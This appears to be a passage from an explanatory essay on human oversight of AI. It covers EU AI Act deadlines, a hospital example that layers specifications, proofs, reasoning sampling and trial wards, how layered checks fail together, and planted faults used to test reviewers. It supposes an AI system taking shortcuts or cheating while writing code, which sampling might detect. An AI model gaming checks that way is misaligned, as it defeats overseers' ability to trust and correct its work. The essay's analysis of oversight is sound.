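None of this applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Credit assessment falls in the first group and medical devices in the second, according to the National Law Review. An amendment adopted in summer 2026 postponed the deadline for lenders, which had been August 2026.

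Article 14 requires less evidence that the safeguard works than medicines law does. A drug company has to show that patients do better with its drug, while a provider has to make effective oversight possible but doesn't have to run a trial showing that overseers prevent harm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to decide when oversight is effective. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but would find it much harder to establish whether a tired pharmacist would press it in time.

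### Combining the kinds of oversight

The hospital can use different kinds of oversight for different parts of the job. Pharmacists and programmers could write the new dose calculator's specification before the AI system starts work, so that the system can't influence the standard it has to meet. They would need to understand the whole specification, which is short, including the rule that the program must not write to patients' notes. They could then verify the code with a proof and hidden test cases, without having to follow the mathematics.

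The staff could also sample the reasoning. Suppose the AI system makes 400 changes while writing the program, and in 20 of them its written reasoning mentions a shortcut that the staff would reject. If they read the reasoning behind 60 changes chosen at random, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. They would then know that the system takes shortcuts and that they should look for the rest. If only one change had the problem, the chance of finding it would be 15%, so sampling is useful for detecting repeated shortcuts but would probably miss an isolated one.

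Last, the hospital could limit the program to one ward until it had a track record there, with a maximum dose built into each pump. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this kind of policy "justified delegation". They would let an AI system do more only when there is evidence that people can trace its actions, limit its authority, detect its failures and recover from them. They offer this as a rule of thumb rather than a tested law. They also argue that a weaker system can deserve more trust than a stronger one. For example, a programming agent whose changes people can test and reverse may be easier to verify than a more capable agent that clicks through someone's account.

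Each layer can catch problems that the others miss. People reading the specification might notice a missing requirement, the proof would expose a mistake in the code, the sample might reveal cheating, and the trial ward might include a patient whose body doesn't fit the proof's assumptions.

### When the layers fail together

Adding layers of checks can create false confidence. If four checks each miss 20% of dangerous programs and fail independently, only one dangerous program in 625 gets past all four. But if 5% of dangerous programs have a fault that none of the checks can detect, at least one in 20 gets through, more than thirty times as many. Those programs would also get past a fifth check with the same weakness.

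The hospital's specification is the most likely source of such a fault. If it allows too much of a drug, the proof will succeed, the hidden cases may contain the same error, and a reviewer who compares the reasoning with the specification will find nothing wrong. The best safeguard is to have at least one check that doesn't depend on the specification. Blood tests on the trial ward, for example, could show that patients were getting too much even if the specification allowed the dose. Using different AI models for the other checks would be a weaker safeguard.

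The other danger is that review becomes a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person approves a computer's decision only because the procedure requires human approval. They cite the warning that human involvement can become an "empty procedural shell". Gaube and colleagues add that bad design can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. The hospital would then be worse off than with no reviewer, since everyone else might be less careful if they believed someone was checking.

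The hospital could find out whether this is happening by slipping 50 faulty proposals a month into the reviewers' work, making sure none reaches a patient, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they reject only ten, they need more time, fewer cases or better tools. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review helps when reviewers miss faults through ordinary human error, but not when they lack the understanding to recognise a type of fault. Planted faults can reveal both problems, but only for faults that someone already knows how to make.

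### Where people would still choose differently

Supporters of all three views could agree on most of the table but disagree about particular decisions. Many people who want explanations would accept an unexplained drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment. Some would refuse the same drug if healthy people had to take it for forty years, because a late harm could affect millions. A supporter of verification might approve that use after a larger trial, with close monitoring.

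A government could use an AI system only to suggest national policies, and reject any that its own economists couldn't defend in public. People who trust the system because of its record on smaller questions would object that this rule rejects its best ideas. Supporters of assisted checking would have other AI systems debate each proposal first, and might accept it if officials could judge every point still in dispute.

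The disagreement is widest over the successor model. A supporter of understanding would wait until researchers could explain what it had learned in training. A supporter of verification might go ahead if outside testers had found no problems after long trials under strict limits, and a supporter of assisted checking might do so if AI critics had reliably caught faults planted in similar designs.

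Manheim and Homewood cite researchers who argued in 2025 that nobody should ever build fully autonomous general systems, and they consider existing methods inadequate for some uses. A patient who takes a drug whose workings are unexplained can weigh the risk and agree to it, but most people whom a dangerous successor AI could harm would have no such choice. Even a company that trusted its own checks would therefore need to justify taking the risk on their behalf.
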